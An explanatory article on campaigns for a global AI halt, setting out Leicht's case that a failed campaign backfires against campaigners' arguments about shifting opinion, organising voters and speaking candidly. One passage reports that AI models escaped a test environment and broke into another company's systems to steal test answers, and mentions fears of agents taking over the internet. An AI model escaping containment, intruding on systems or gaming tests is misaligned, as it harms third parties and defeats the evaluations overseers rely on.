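# Side effects of a failed campaign for a global AI halt

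## What a campaign for a global AI halt asks for and how it can fail

A global halt on AI is a binding ban on developing AI beyond a set level of capability, covering every country able to do so. No such halt exists, but since 2023 a loose collection of research institutes, protest groups, scientists and politicians has campaigned for one or for something close to it, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. People disagree about whether a halt would be wise, and also about what effects the campaign would have if it failed. Some critics expect a failed campaign to push AI development towards less careful companies, discredit people who worry about AI safety, or create the conditions for a sudden jump in capability later. Supporters reply that campaigning moves governments towards useful rules even when no halt follows. Much of this disagreement depends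 on what campaigners ask for and how they fail.

### What campaigners want stopped

The demand began small, with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training, for at least six months, any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have applied to most AI research or to any product already on sale.

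Later proposals are longer-lasting and far more intrusive. PauseAI (2024), a protest group, wants all UN member states to sign a treaty that sets up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Large training runs would need the agency's approval, and developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI accepts that such a guarantee may never be possible. Companies passed GPT-4's level long ago, so the proposal, read literally, would now forbid work they do routinely.

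The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the current race, has published the most detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and monitor those above 10²². By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a publicly available Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the limit is below what it took to train existing models. People could keep using those models. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

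The coalition would also ban research into better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think the plan would fail without it, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations to train would take fewer than 10²⁴, and its developer could train it without exceeding the limit. They would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and governments had strong controls on misuse, which might take decades.

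### Why they want it everywhere

The argument for making a halt worldwide is that any capable developer left out would catch up. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures are rough, but the argument does not depend on their precision, because a halt that leaves out a capable developer lasts about as long as that developer takes to catch up.

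PauseAI also argues that no country or company will give up a competitive advantage for long while others carry on. Yet its proposal urges individual countries to act now, and names California as a good place to start. A country that took this advice would create the situation the global demand is meant to avoid, in which one country holds back while others carry on. PauseAI itself warns that a badly executed pause can backfire.

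### How a halt differs from its neighbours

A slowdown, or "pacing", means deliberately slowing progress in AI capabilities without stopping it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. MIRI considers that too little. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it advises against merely keeping a future shutdown possible, because it believes the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in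 time. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* presents a middle position, a treaty under which countries pause when AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable.

A ban on superintelligence forbids an end product, usually defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks. How close this comes to a halt depends on where the regulator draws the line. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous abilities, so MIRI's researchers set their limit far below superintelligence, and their version stops frontier development altogether. A ban that applied only to superintelligence itself would let companies develop anything short of it. Supporters also disagree about what to call the ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the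 usual sense" in a comment published in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The AI Safety Newsletter used the word "moratorium" when reporting on the same statement.

A moratorium on data centres is further from a global halt. It stops construction of the buildings that house AI chips, usually in one place and often because of concerns about electricity or water use. Chips already installed keep running, research continues, and developers can build somewhere else. If algorithms improve threefold a year, capability can keep rising on existing hardware.

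Real campaigns mix these demands. In autumn 2026, video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them promoted Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Its organisers also endorse a prohibition on building smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree.

### Timeline

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter. It has 31,810 signatures.
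- October 2025: the institute releases its statement on superintelligence, asking for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, covered it on 24 October. It has since gathered about 134,000 signatures.
- Early 2026: MIRI's draft agreement appears in the proceedings of an AI safety conference. In March a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups issues the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose text, reproduced in *Say No To Reckless AI*, includes the same prohibition.
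- 28 July 2026: AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, calls for a slowdown. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorse the call the same day.
- 21–23 September 2026: twenty-two countries adopt a declaration that AI must stay under human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres asks for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejects any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, recounts.
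- 23 September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders unveils a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The campaigner Andrea Miotti makes the case for prohibition in *Time* in Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Around the same time more than 60 organisations and experts demand a worldwide stop, the subject of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.
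- Early December 2026: no global halt is in force, and the campaign continues.

### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

The call of 12 September is easy to mistake for a victory of the halt campaign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

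He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now, if used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

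Amodei argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He concludes that until a wider agreement exists, the democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. MIRI's researchers start from the same fear about rivals and conclude that everyone must stop.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. Eastern time. At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through. The companies committed to less than the headlines suggested. Altman promised access for outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), but neither article reports a company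 naming a speed it would keep to.

Prominent campaigners did not embrace the companies as allies either. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, president of MIRI, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which rejects Anthropic's description of itself as a safety company.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is to win no restriction at all. After the 2023 letter, laboratories did not pause, and according to the Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* they kept accelerating, with vast investment in infrastructure. Two of the claimed side effects can follow from the demand alone, so they can occur whether a campaign fails this way or gets further. One is backlash, meaning opposition that the campaign provokes beyond what would have existed anyway. The other is lost credibility, for instance if campaigners warn of a disaster that does not arrive when expected.

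A campaign can also end in rules weaker than a halt. Several American states now have frontier AI safety laws that require much less than a halt, and the lead sponsors of three of them urged stronger protection in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Someone who wanted development stopped would consider such laws a failure, but they may bring oversight that would otherwise be missing. Most of the hoped-for benefits of an unsuccessful campaign would come from this kind of oversight. The existence of these state laws doesn't show that halt campaigners helped bring them about.

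Under a partial halt, some countries or companies stop while others continue. No country has tried this with frontier AI. The Sanders bill would come close if passed, since an American statute would not bind developers in China. Only this kind of failure can cause displacement, the movement of development to places or companies outside the restriction, because some developers must stop while others continue. The harm from displacement depends on the leakage rate (the share of the stopped work that reappears outside the restriction) and on how careful the developers who pick up that work are.

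A lapsed halt takes effect and then ends before it has served its purpose, because governments lift it, break it or let it expire. Again, there is no true example in AI. The closest is a small case from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls and then restored access, as Nolan reported. The case shows how briefly a restriction can last, but it covered access to finished models, and development could go on.

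A halt can produce the sudden jump that critics fear only if it ends. They worry about overhang, which is progress that the available hardware and methods would allow but a restriction has prevented. If chips and ideas accumulate during a halt, developers can use them all at once when it ends. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, but they concede that a country that abandoned the agreement might then build superintelligence quickly. A partial halt can also lapse, which could lead to both displacement and a jump.

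### Judging an unfinished campaign

The campaign is still running, so evidence from 2026 is provisional. Someone who judged it in August 2026 would have missed the Sanders bill and the industry's September turn towards pacing, and someone who judges it in December may miss as much. It is too early to say that the campaign has failed, except on particular demands whose moment has passed, such as the six-month pause demanded in 2023.

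Every claimed effect also needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the campaign. It is hard to tell, for example, whether campaigners contributed to the September call for a slowdown, which came three and a half years after they first asked for a pause. Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, and he dismissed the earlier pause idea. Campaigners may still have made the call more likely, but his essay is not enough evidence to tell.

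The same test applies to harms. On the day the essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and others argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Sacks also suggested that the companies might be seeking favourable regulation. He was criticising an industry proposal that ruled out a halt. Such opposition counts against the halt campaign only if the campaign created or strengthened it.

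## The case that a failed campaign leaves the world worse off

Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* (2026) makes the fullest case that campaigning for a halt does harm if it fails. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, wrote the essay for readers who care mainly, or only, about preventing a catastrophe. He sets aside the economic and strategic harm a halt would do, which is the basis of most objections, because someone who expects AI to end in disaster will accept a great deal of harm to prevent it. He argues that such a person should still oppose the campaign because it will probably lose, any law it did win would probably be the wrong one, and the attempt damages the politics of AI. His argument doesn't require a working global halt to be bad, whereas Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, opposes even a successful one.

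The essay appeared on 31 March 2026 in Leicht's newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht treats the bill as a kind of halt because he expects a construction ban to crash the AI market, which would stall AI progress.

### A hand he would rather keep

Leicht starts by claiming that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, which many campaigners would dispute. Researchers have made each technical breakthrough about as soon as the hardware could support it, so little overhang has built up. Progress has to wait for new chips and buildings, which gives society some time to notice and correct problems. Because development needs huge facilities, regulators also know whom to watch. Several private companies lead the field, which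 he prefers to a monopolist or a government project because they must compete for staff and please customers. Democracies control most of the supply chain, so their legislatures have some power over the technology.

He thinks these conditions are partly luck and might not survive an interruption, so he sees no reason to risk them. Investors who lost their money in a halt might not return. Governments and rivals that once overlooked AI now know what it can do, and they could lead a second attempt to develop it from the start.

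A supporter of a halt objected that nobody proposes to reshuffle anything and that the purpose is to gain time to improve the situation. The essayist conceded that the essay had not worked this point out, then explained how a halt could cause a reshuffle. AI companies depend on investors who are paying for expansion, so a halt would badly damage them even if today's models stayed in use. Everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible, and those who wanted it would look for other methods, perhaps ones designed to escape inspection. The next push might depend far less on a supply chain that democracies control.

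This answer is coherent, but it rests on two forecasts, about investors and research, and he gives little evidence for either. The conditions have also become less favourable since March. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, hardware supply now limits progress less than it did, and the time for correction is shrinking. Campaigners also think competition between several companies causes haste, so they don't consider it good luck.

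How much harm a reshuffle could do depends on how dangerous the present course is. Leicht accepts that catastrophe matters most, but not that it is the likely outcome. If the present course carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, a botched halt that raised it to 20% would double the danger. If the chance is already 80%, a mistake can add at most 20 percentage points, while a success could remove up to 80. The argument should therefore persuade people who share the campaigners' values but think the odds are fairly good, and not MIRI's researchers, who regard extinction as likely.

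### How the treaty drops out

Leicht expects the campaign to lose in Congress. Its support comes from the populist left and the populist right, and earlier ideas that appealed to both, such as a cap on credit card interest, have made little progress. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition. Many of those votes belong to moderates, who would not want to defend siding with both fringes.

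He also argues that the campaign could win only with the votes of nearly everyone who has a complaint against AI, including people who fear for their jobs, object to the environmental impact of data centres, distrust big technology companies or worry about extinction. A similar alliance had already fought federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, but its members only had to agree that those attempts were bad. To write a law, they would have to agree on its contents, and almost every other group in the alliance has a larger lobby than the people worried about catastrophe. Those people might get a halt without a ban on chip exports, or limits on releasing models but not on developing them internally.

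He thinks the treaty would be the hardest part to keep. The bill's sponsors would want a victory before the presidential primaries, and negotiating with dozens of governments would take far longer. He expects that sponsors with a domestic majority ready to vote would pass the domestic part, campaign on it and promise to deal with other countries later.

Campaigners often complain that opponents misrepresent them on this point. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that real-world debate has mostly failed to get past the false claim that a halt must be unilateral. That complaint doesn't undermine Leicht's argument, because he accepts that campaigners want every country included but predicts that legislators won't wait for that.

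The record so far fits part of his prediction, since both bills that Sanders launched in 2026 are domestic. Yet the data-centre bill restricts chip exports, one of the provisions he expected a broad alliance to give up. A new bill contains whatever its sponsors want, so the restriction is weak evidence of what would survive bargaining. Congress has also had little time to act. In an interview published as ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he said that many lawmakers were avoiding the issue, unsure what to ask for, and would wait for polling from after the midterm elections, which took place only in November.

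He also wrote that he had seen no serious suggestion for bringing so many countries into line. He acknowledges that technically sound designs exist, but he sees no political route to adopting one. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan that recommends a deal between all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade. The plan asks for less than a halt, so it might be easier to win support for. But two months later President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which suggests that the doubts about a political route were sound.

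### The dispute over a second-best halt

In most areas of policy a weakened law is still some progress, but Leicht thinks a halt is an exception because its value depends on global participation, the provision most likely to be dropped. If only the United States stopped, chips, money and skilled people would in time move elsewhere. Development would resume beyond the reach of American voters, under people who had learned to guard against political interference. One country outside the halt would be enough, since it would attract the investment and its leaders might gain at home by defying an unpopular America. He argues that export controls would not prevent this for long, because supply chains can move and whoever already has chips abroad can pool them.

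MIRI and PauseAI accept much of this, which is why they ask for a worldwide agreement. But a brief, leaky domestic halt isn't necessarily worse than none. The six months or so before a Chinese company caught up would be a gain if researchers used the time to make AI safer, though it would do harm if careful developers merely gave up their lead. Leicht's conclusion holds only if the developers who take over are more dangerous than those who stopped, by enough to outweigh whatever the delay achieved. He mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it. Some campaigners would welcome a data-centre moratorium for the delay alone.

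The supporter who had objected to the card-player argument also doubted that a purely American halt would ever take effect. He expected the national security establishment to oppose it strongly, and the president to either veto it or use the occasion to negotiate an international version. His opponent replied that this forecast requires officials who are too weak or uninterested to kill a popular law, yet strong enough to delay it for months or years while diplomats work out a treaty. He also thought that a movement able to win over 60 senators would probably sway the president too.

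He argues persuasively that resistance would seldom turn a domestic bill into a treaty. But resistance might well stop the bill, and then development would not move elsewhere. If a veto is likely, the campaign is less likely to produce the law he fears, and his case depends more on how the campaign affects politics while it is losing.

### Enough power to do harm

The same critic objected more broadly that the whole argument depends on campaigners having enough influence to make a halt popular but not enough to affect what the law says, which the critic found hard to picture. The critic thought that a movement against AI was forming anyway, and that people worried about extinction would do better to join and steer it.

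Leicht agreed that the movement would form with or without the campaigners. He denied that the range of influence he had in mind was narrow, because a small group that gets enough attention can help make a slogan popular, but to secure a treaty it must persuade much larger allies to accept delay and expense for something most of them care little about. He added that he mainly expected the campaigners to damage their own cause by attaching it to a movement they could not direct.

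His argument is logically stronger here. Popularising a demand takes much less power than controlling its details, so a group could plausibly do the first without being able to do the second. The critic's next reply is harder for him to answer. Stopping AI is an obvious idea, and if the people worried about extinction have little influence, other members of the movement would probably have taken it up without them. Once he agrees to this, he can hold the campaigners responsible for only a small part of any bad domestic law that results. He can still hold them responsible for how their association with the movement affects their own reputation.

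Krueger (2026), in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, gives a different reason to expect few second-best outcomes. He thinks the public will move quickly from too little concern to govern AI seriously to so much concern that getting rid of advanced chips looks moderate. He argues that people can understand and trust a plain stop, while technical schemes depend on details that are easy to get wrong and on authorities that few people trust. If opinion does move like that, campaigners will rarely have to settle for half of what they want. However, the state frontier safety laws show that governments can hold a middle position, at least for a while. A public that wants something simple may also be content with the domestic ban that Leicht fears, since it is simpler than a global one.

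### What defeat leaves behind

Leicht expects damage even if no restriction passes. Politicians who favour some regulation need to show donors and voters that they are not against technology, and condemning a halt is the easiest way to do it. Moderate Democrats attacked the data-centre bill within hours, and he sees no friendly moderates who could benefit from appearing alongside its radical sponsors. He fears that campaigners will have given the natural supporters of modest regulation something to denounce, when they may have hoped to make such regulation look reasonable.

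A related argument concerns political capital, the limited goodwill advocates can draw on when they make requests. Most AI safety advocates in the United States have asked for basic reporting and transparency, which opponents find hard to attack. An advocate who openly wants a halt but would settle for less is an easier target. Opponents can quote the demand for a halt, ignore the rest, and present a reporting rule as the first step towards destroying America's main technological advantage. Replying that the halt would be international does not help much, because the attack can work even if it is inaccurate.

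The harm is real but hard to measure. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. It did not call for a halt, but opponents misrepresented it anyway, and the governor vetoed it. People willing to exaggerate a modest bill can do so without a genuine demand for a halt. Such a demand may make their exaggeration more believable, and the campaign is responsible only for that added credibility.

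Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* described another kind of damage in September 2025, two months after ninety-nine senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht attributes the result largely to the senators' belief that public opposition to the moratorium was genuine. If AI safety groups had visibly built that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as the work of a few funders, and senior officials were already tracking who paid for AI safety advocacy. Organised campaigning could therefore reduce the influence of public support that already existed.

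PauseAI did take part in that fight, but he explains in a footnote that it caused no such harm because its contribution was tiny next to that of Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser. So the damage did not happen in the example he chose. A larger campaign could still cause it, and the present one is larger.

He also warned in that essay that popular movements are slow to change their demands, because activists tend to treat a new demand as a betrayal of the old one, while useful AI policy depends on technical facts that keep changing. His example was PauseAI's proposal to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, which he already considered unworkable in 2025. Others can also easily take over a movement with fixed demands and a changing membership, and he expected general hostility to technology companies to crowd out concern about catastrophe. By April 2026, Leicht (2026)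 was questioning in *Seductive Salience* whether getting Sanders to talk about AI safety counts as a victory.

He wants to protect a gradual plan from all this. Governments would first require transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and hire people able to use the information. They would then build up a closely supervised market of independent assessors, and later pass narrow laws to address the failings the assessors found. If the assessors found a danger that no narrow law could remove, someone would have to start arguing for a halt from scratch, possibly with little time left. He accepts some of that risk because he does not believe that anyone knows enough about the technology's future to justify drastic action now.

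The halt campaign has not prevented progress on parts of the plan, such as state safety laws and access for outside evaluators, though that progress might have been faster without the campaign.

### Harms outside Congress

Leicht writes mainly about American legislation, but a campaign could also do harm outside legislatures. Campaigners' warnings about AI's power may convince governments that they should build it first, which would intensify the competition the campaigners want to end. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may take later ones less seriously. AI companies may unite against the campaign, play down the risks and give their safety researchers less money and influence. A few followers may turn to violence.

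Other harms would come from restrictions that fall short of a lasting global halt. A weak law could keep safety staff busy with paperwork that reduces no serious risk. A halt that exempted national security would push AI work into military programmes, where outsiders see less and weapons get more attention. Under a treaty, some governments might cheat in secret while others made false accusations of cheating, and these disputes could themselves be dangerous. Overhang would add to the danger when a halt lapsed.

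Supporters of a halt reply that most of these dangers are only reasons a halt might not work, which doesn't show that carrying on is safer. That is a reasonable defence of their goal but a weaker defence of the campaign, because anyone deciding whether to campaign has to allow for the chance of failing. They have a better answer on hostility from the industry, which they say was there already. That hostility isn't evidence against them without some estimate of how much the campaign added to it.

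A halt could also come too early. If it were imposed while models were still too weak to teach researchers much, the public might see it as pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. This is untested because no halt has happened, but the 2023 demand for a six-month pause offers a partial comparison. Amodei dismissed that demand as premature and still called for a slowdown in 2026, so at least in his case, an early, unsuccessful demand did not prevent later support for slowing down.

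## The case that campaigning pays even without a halt

Campaigners have answers to Leicht that don't depend on winning a halt. They think campaigning makes it possible to discuss a demand that once seemed absurd, creates a group of voters politicians have to answer to, and is an honest way to tell people how large the danger is. Some would add that if continuing AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, trying to prevent it is worth a worse political climate. These claims often appear together, but they need different evidence.

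### From unthinkable to discussable

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US (a separate organisation from PauseAI), argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that people badly underestimate how fast political opinion can move. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. She thinks people forget where it used to be because they judge themselves against those around them. Someone who felt more tolerant than average in 2000 remembers being tolerant and assumes they already held today's views. She recalls that almost none of the older people she knew in 2000 supported same-sex marriage. She argues that people who forget such resistance will wrongly assume that today's resistance to a halt is permanent.

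When she began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible because voters didn't care enough and extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement. Others in the technology world said governments could not stop progress and would be wrong to try. About three years later, she lists four changes. Voters rank AI above guns and abortion. Mitt Romney, a former presidential candidate, has called the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority. The White House has used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model. And David Sacks, who had wanted government to leave the industry alone, shared an opinion piece, with the caption "Yes", arguing that development should stop immediately if the AI chiefs' own warnings were true.

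Same-sex marriage won, but many causes that looked just as hopeless at the start never did. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* uses the same example to argue that anyone can tell a tidy story about a shift in opinion after it happens, but nobody writes about the campaigns that vanished. The essay describes two campaigns that went badly. Animal rights activists have spent decades trying to make eating meat unacceptable, using tactics from billboards to thrown paint, and most people still eat it. In 2020, activists adopted the slogan "Defund the Police" on the theory that it would make milder reforms look moderate. Republicans attributed the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and the milder reforms suffered by association.

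The police example is the more awkward one for Elmore, because that demand did enter mainstream debate and for a while dominated American politicians' discussion of policing. Getting a demand into mainstream debate is therefore not a gain in itself, since opponents may then define what it means. But a critic picked these two failures and a campaigner picked the one success, so neither choice proves much. A fair test would list the demands that seemed hopeless at some past date and record what happened to them and to similar but milder proposals.

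The analogy also fits AI poorly. Supporters of same-sex marriage had to change people's minds about it, but a pause, by Elmore's own account, polled well as soon as the Future of Life Institute called for one in 2023. The experts complained that few voters cared much about it, and events can make voters care about an issue without a campaign.

Dislike of AI is widespread, but much of the concern is about money and work. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found negative views ahead in all of them. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. A Blue Rose Research poll, covered in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, matches Elmore's claim that AI outranks guns and abortion, and it links the issue's rise to economic fears. *More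 U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup figures showing that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. In August, a survey described in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* again found that job replacement was the main fear. Data centres add to the hostility. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported majorities for both views.

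Fear for human survival is also common. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, the poll was taken soon after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Campaigners may have taught some of these people how to interpret the news, but no poll cited here can separate that influence from the effect of the news.

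Elmore's other examples are weaker than they look. She offers no evidence that campaigners influenced the export controls, and Anthropic restored access within weeks. Romney had already written AI safety legislation in 2024, so it isn't clear that campaigning changed his mind. Sacks endorsed a conditional statement, which someone can accept while thinking the warnings are exaggerated and not wanting anything stopped. In September he opposed even a slowdown.

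A better example is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and co-founders from Google and OpenAI. Senior people in the industry can now publicly ask for the means to slow it down. But the reason they gave was that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and they asked for less than a halt.

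### Voters a politician can count

PauseAI's own case is about incentives. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, explains it through an imaginary meeting. A policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament, who believes what she hears but does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and none of her constituents has ever mentioned the subject. If hundreds of them had been writing to her for six months, she would be politically able to act on the same briefing. She would also be safer, because a politician who turns out to be wrong suffers less when others made the same mistake.

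Something like this story happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that an organised public would help any serious safety policy. They ask for a pause because they think it would gain the most time and that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of options. They would back a better measure if one appeared. They also expect political openings to come suddenly, after some shock, and to benefit only groups that are already organised. This claim is stronger than Elmore's because it doesn't require campaigners to have caused public concern. If an incident alarmed the public, the campaign would supply a demand and volunteers to press it.

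A single remark by one MEP is weak evidence for a general rule, and a politician who would rather not act can always ask to hear from more voters. The rule also has exceptions, and Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed on an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They reply, plausibly, that the incentives to continue are far stronger with AI.

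The claim that an organised public helps, whatever law results, is harder to defend, because it holds only if the voters and the organisers want roughly the same thing. A volunteer director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimated, in a comment on the essay, that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The group's second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", deliberately starts from employment. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recommends something similar, because everyday worries may be what gets extinction risk on to the political agenda.

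Campaigning on present-day harms may work as recruitment. PauseAI reports that people who joined its London march in February over such harms had come to support a pause by the closing assembly. However, a legislator who receives a thousand letters about jobs can satisfy the writers with a law about jobs instead of a pause. PauseAI has prepared for some kinds of drift. Its local groups sign a common charter, and the central body can withdraw their right to use the name. These rules control what the groups say, but they don't address Leicht's worry about what ends up in the bill.

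One reader relayed the worry that AI companies would capture a movement against AI and use the resulting regulation to entrench themselves. Another rightly answered that this counts against campaigning only if campaigning would be worse than doing nothing or than some other plausible plan. If such a movement is forming anyway, as Leicht's critic thought, PauseAI may at least keep part of it focused on the risk of catastrophe.

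The Quinnipiac results suggest that a constituency could do the most good by pressing for safety standards. Offered four options for American AI companies, 30% of respondents chose a stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% chose a slowdown. But 86% supported independent safety standards even if they delayed development. Politicians who want such standards already have public support and lack only voters who will reward or punish them on the issue. People recruited to demand a halt could supply that pressure, provided they treated standards as progress. One small sign of the effect PauseAI predicts came after the Brussels conference, when Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act, suggested extending the EU's code of practice to restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds. PauseAI credits the conference, though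 so far it is only a suggestion.

Voters also have the most influence over politicians who need their votes. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. A movement of people worried about AI would therefore, for now, have fewer votes to offer Republican politicians than Democratic ones.

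### Saying how bad it is

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) argues for candour. It writes that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give the public a watered-down version. It thinks audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. It expects ordinary bargaining to weaken safety laws until they are useless, and it accepts that it may lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt.

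Nate Soares, its president, took this further in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as more or less a demand for annual safety reports, which understates what it required. He asks why supporters who believed that everyone might die wanted so little, and he thinks listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive. His evidence is that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance attacked AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China and as protection for established companies. They treated regulation as a dispute about an ordinary industry, and he thinks the bill's cautious language encouraged them to.

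He also points to the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They showed it to about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. At a dinner with an elected official, other guests raised only modest worries, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that the process could start within three years.

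Soares acknowledges that most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and that no member of Congress who liked it in private would say so publicly. Praising a book is also much easier than voting for what it recommends. Still, his examples suggest that some powerful people will listen to a plain account of the danger.

People can describe the danger plainly without demanding a halt. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a reader who disagrees with Soares about many things agreed that people should state their concerns without embarrassment, and added that the concern could simply be that the threat of extinction is real and society should do more about it. Amodei's September essay did something like this. People have to demand a halt to be honest only if they think nothing less would be enough, and it would be dishonest for someone who privately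 wants modest rules to ask for a halt as an opening bid.

*You aren't in charge of the Overton window* also favours plain speech, because people who state their real view learn which objections recur and where their own view is wrong. It is sceptical that anyone can predict how a statement will shift opinion years later. That counts against choosing a demand for its expected effect on the Overton window, but not against Soares's advice to say what one believes.

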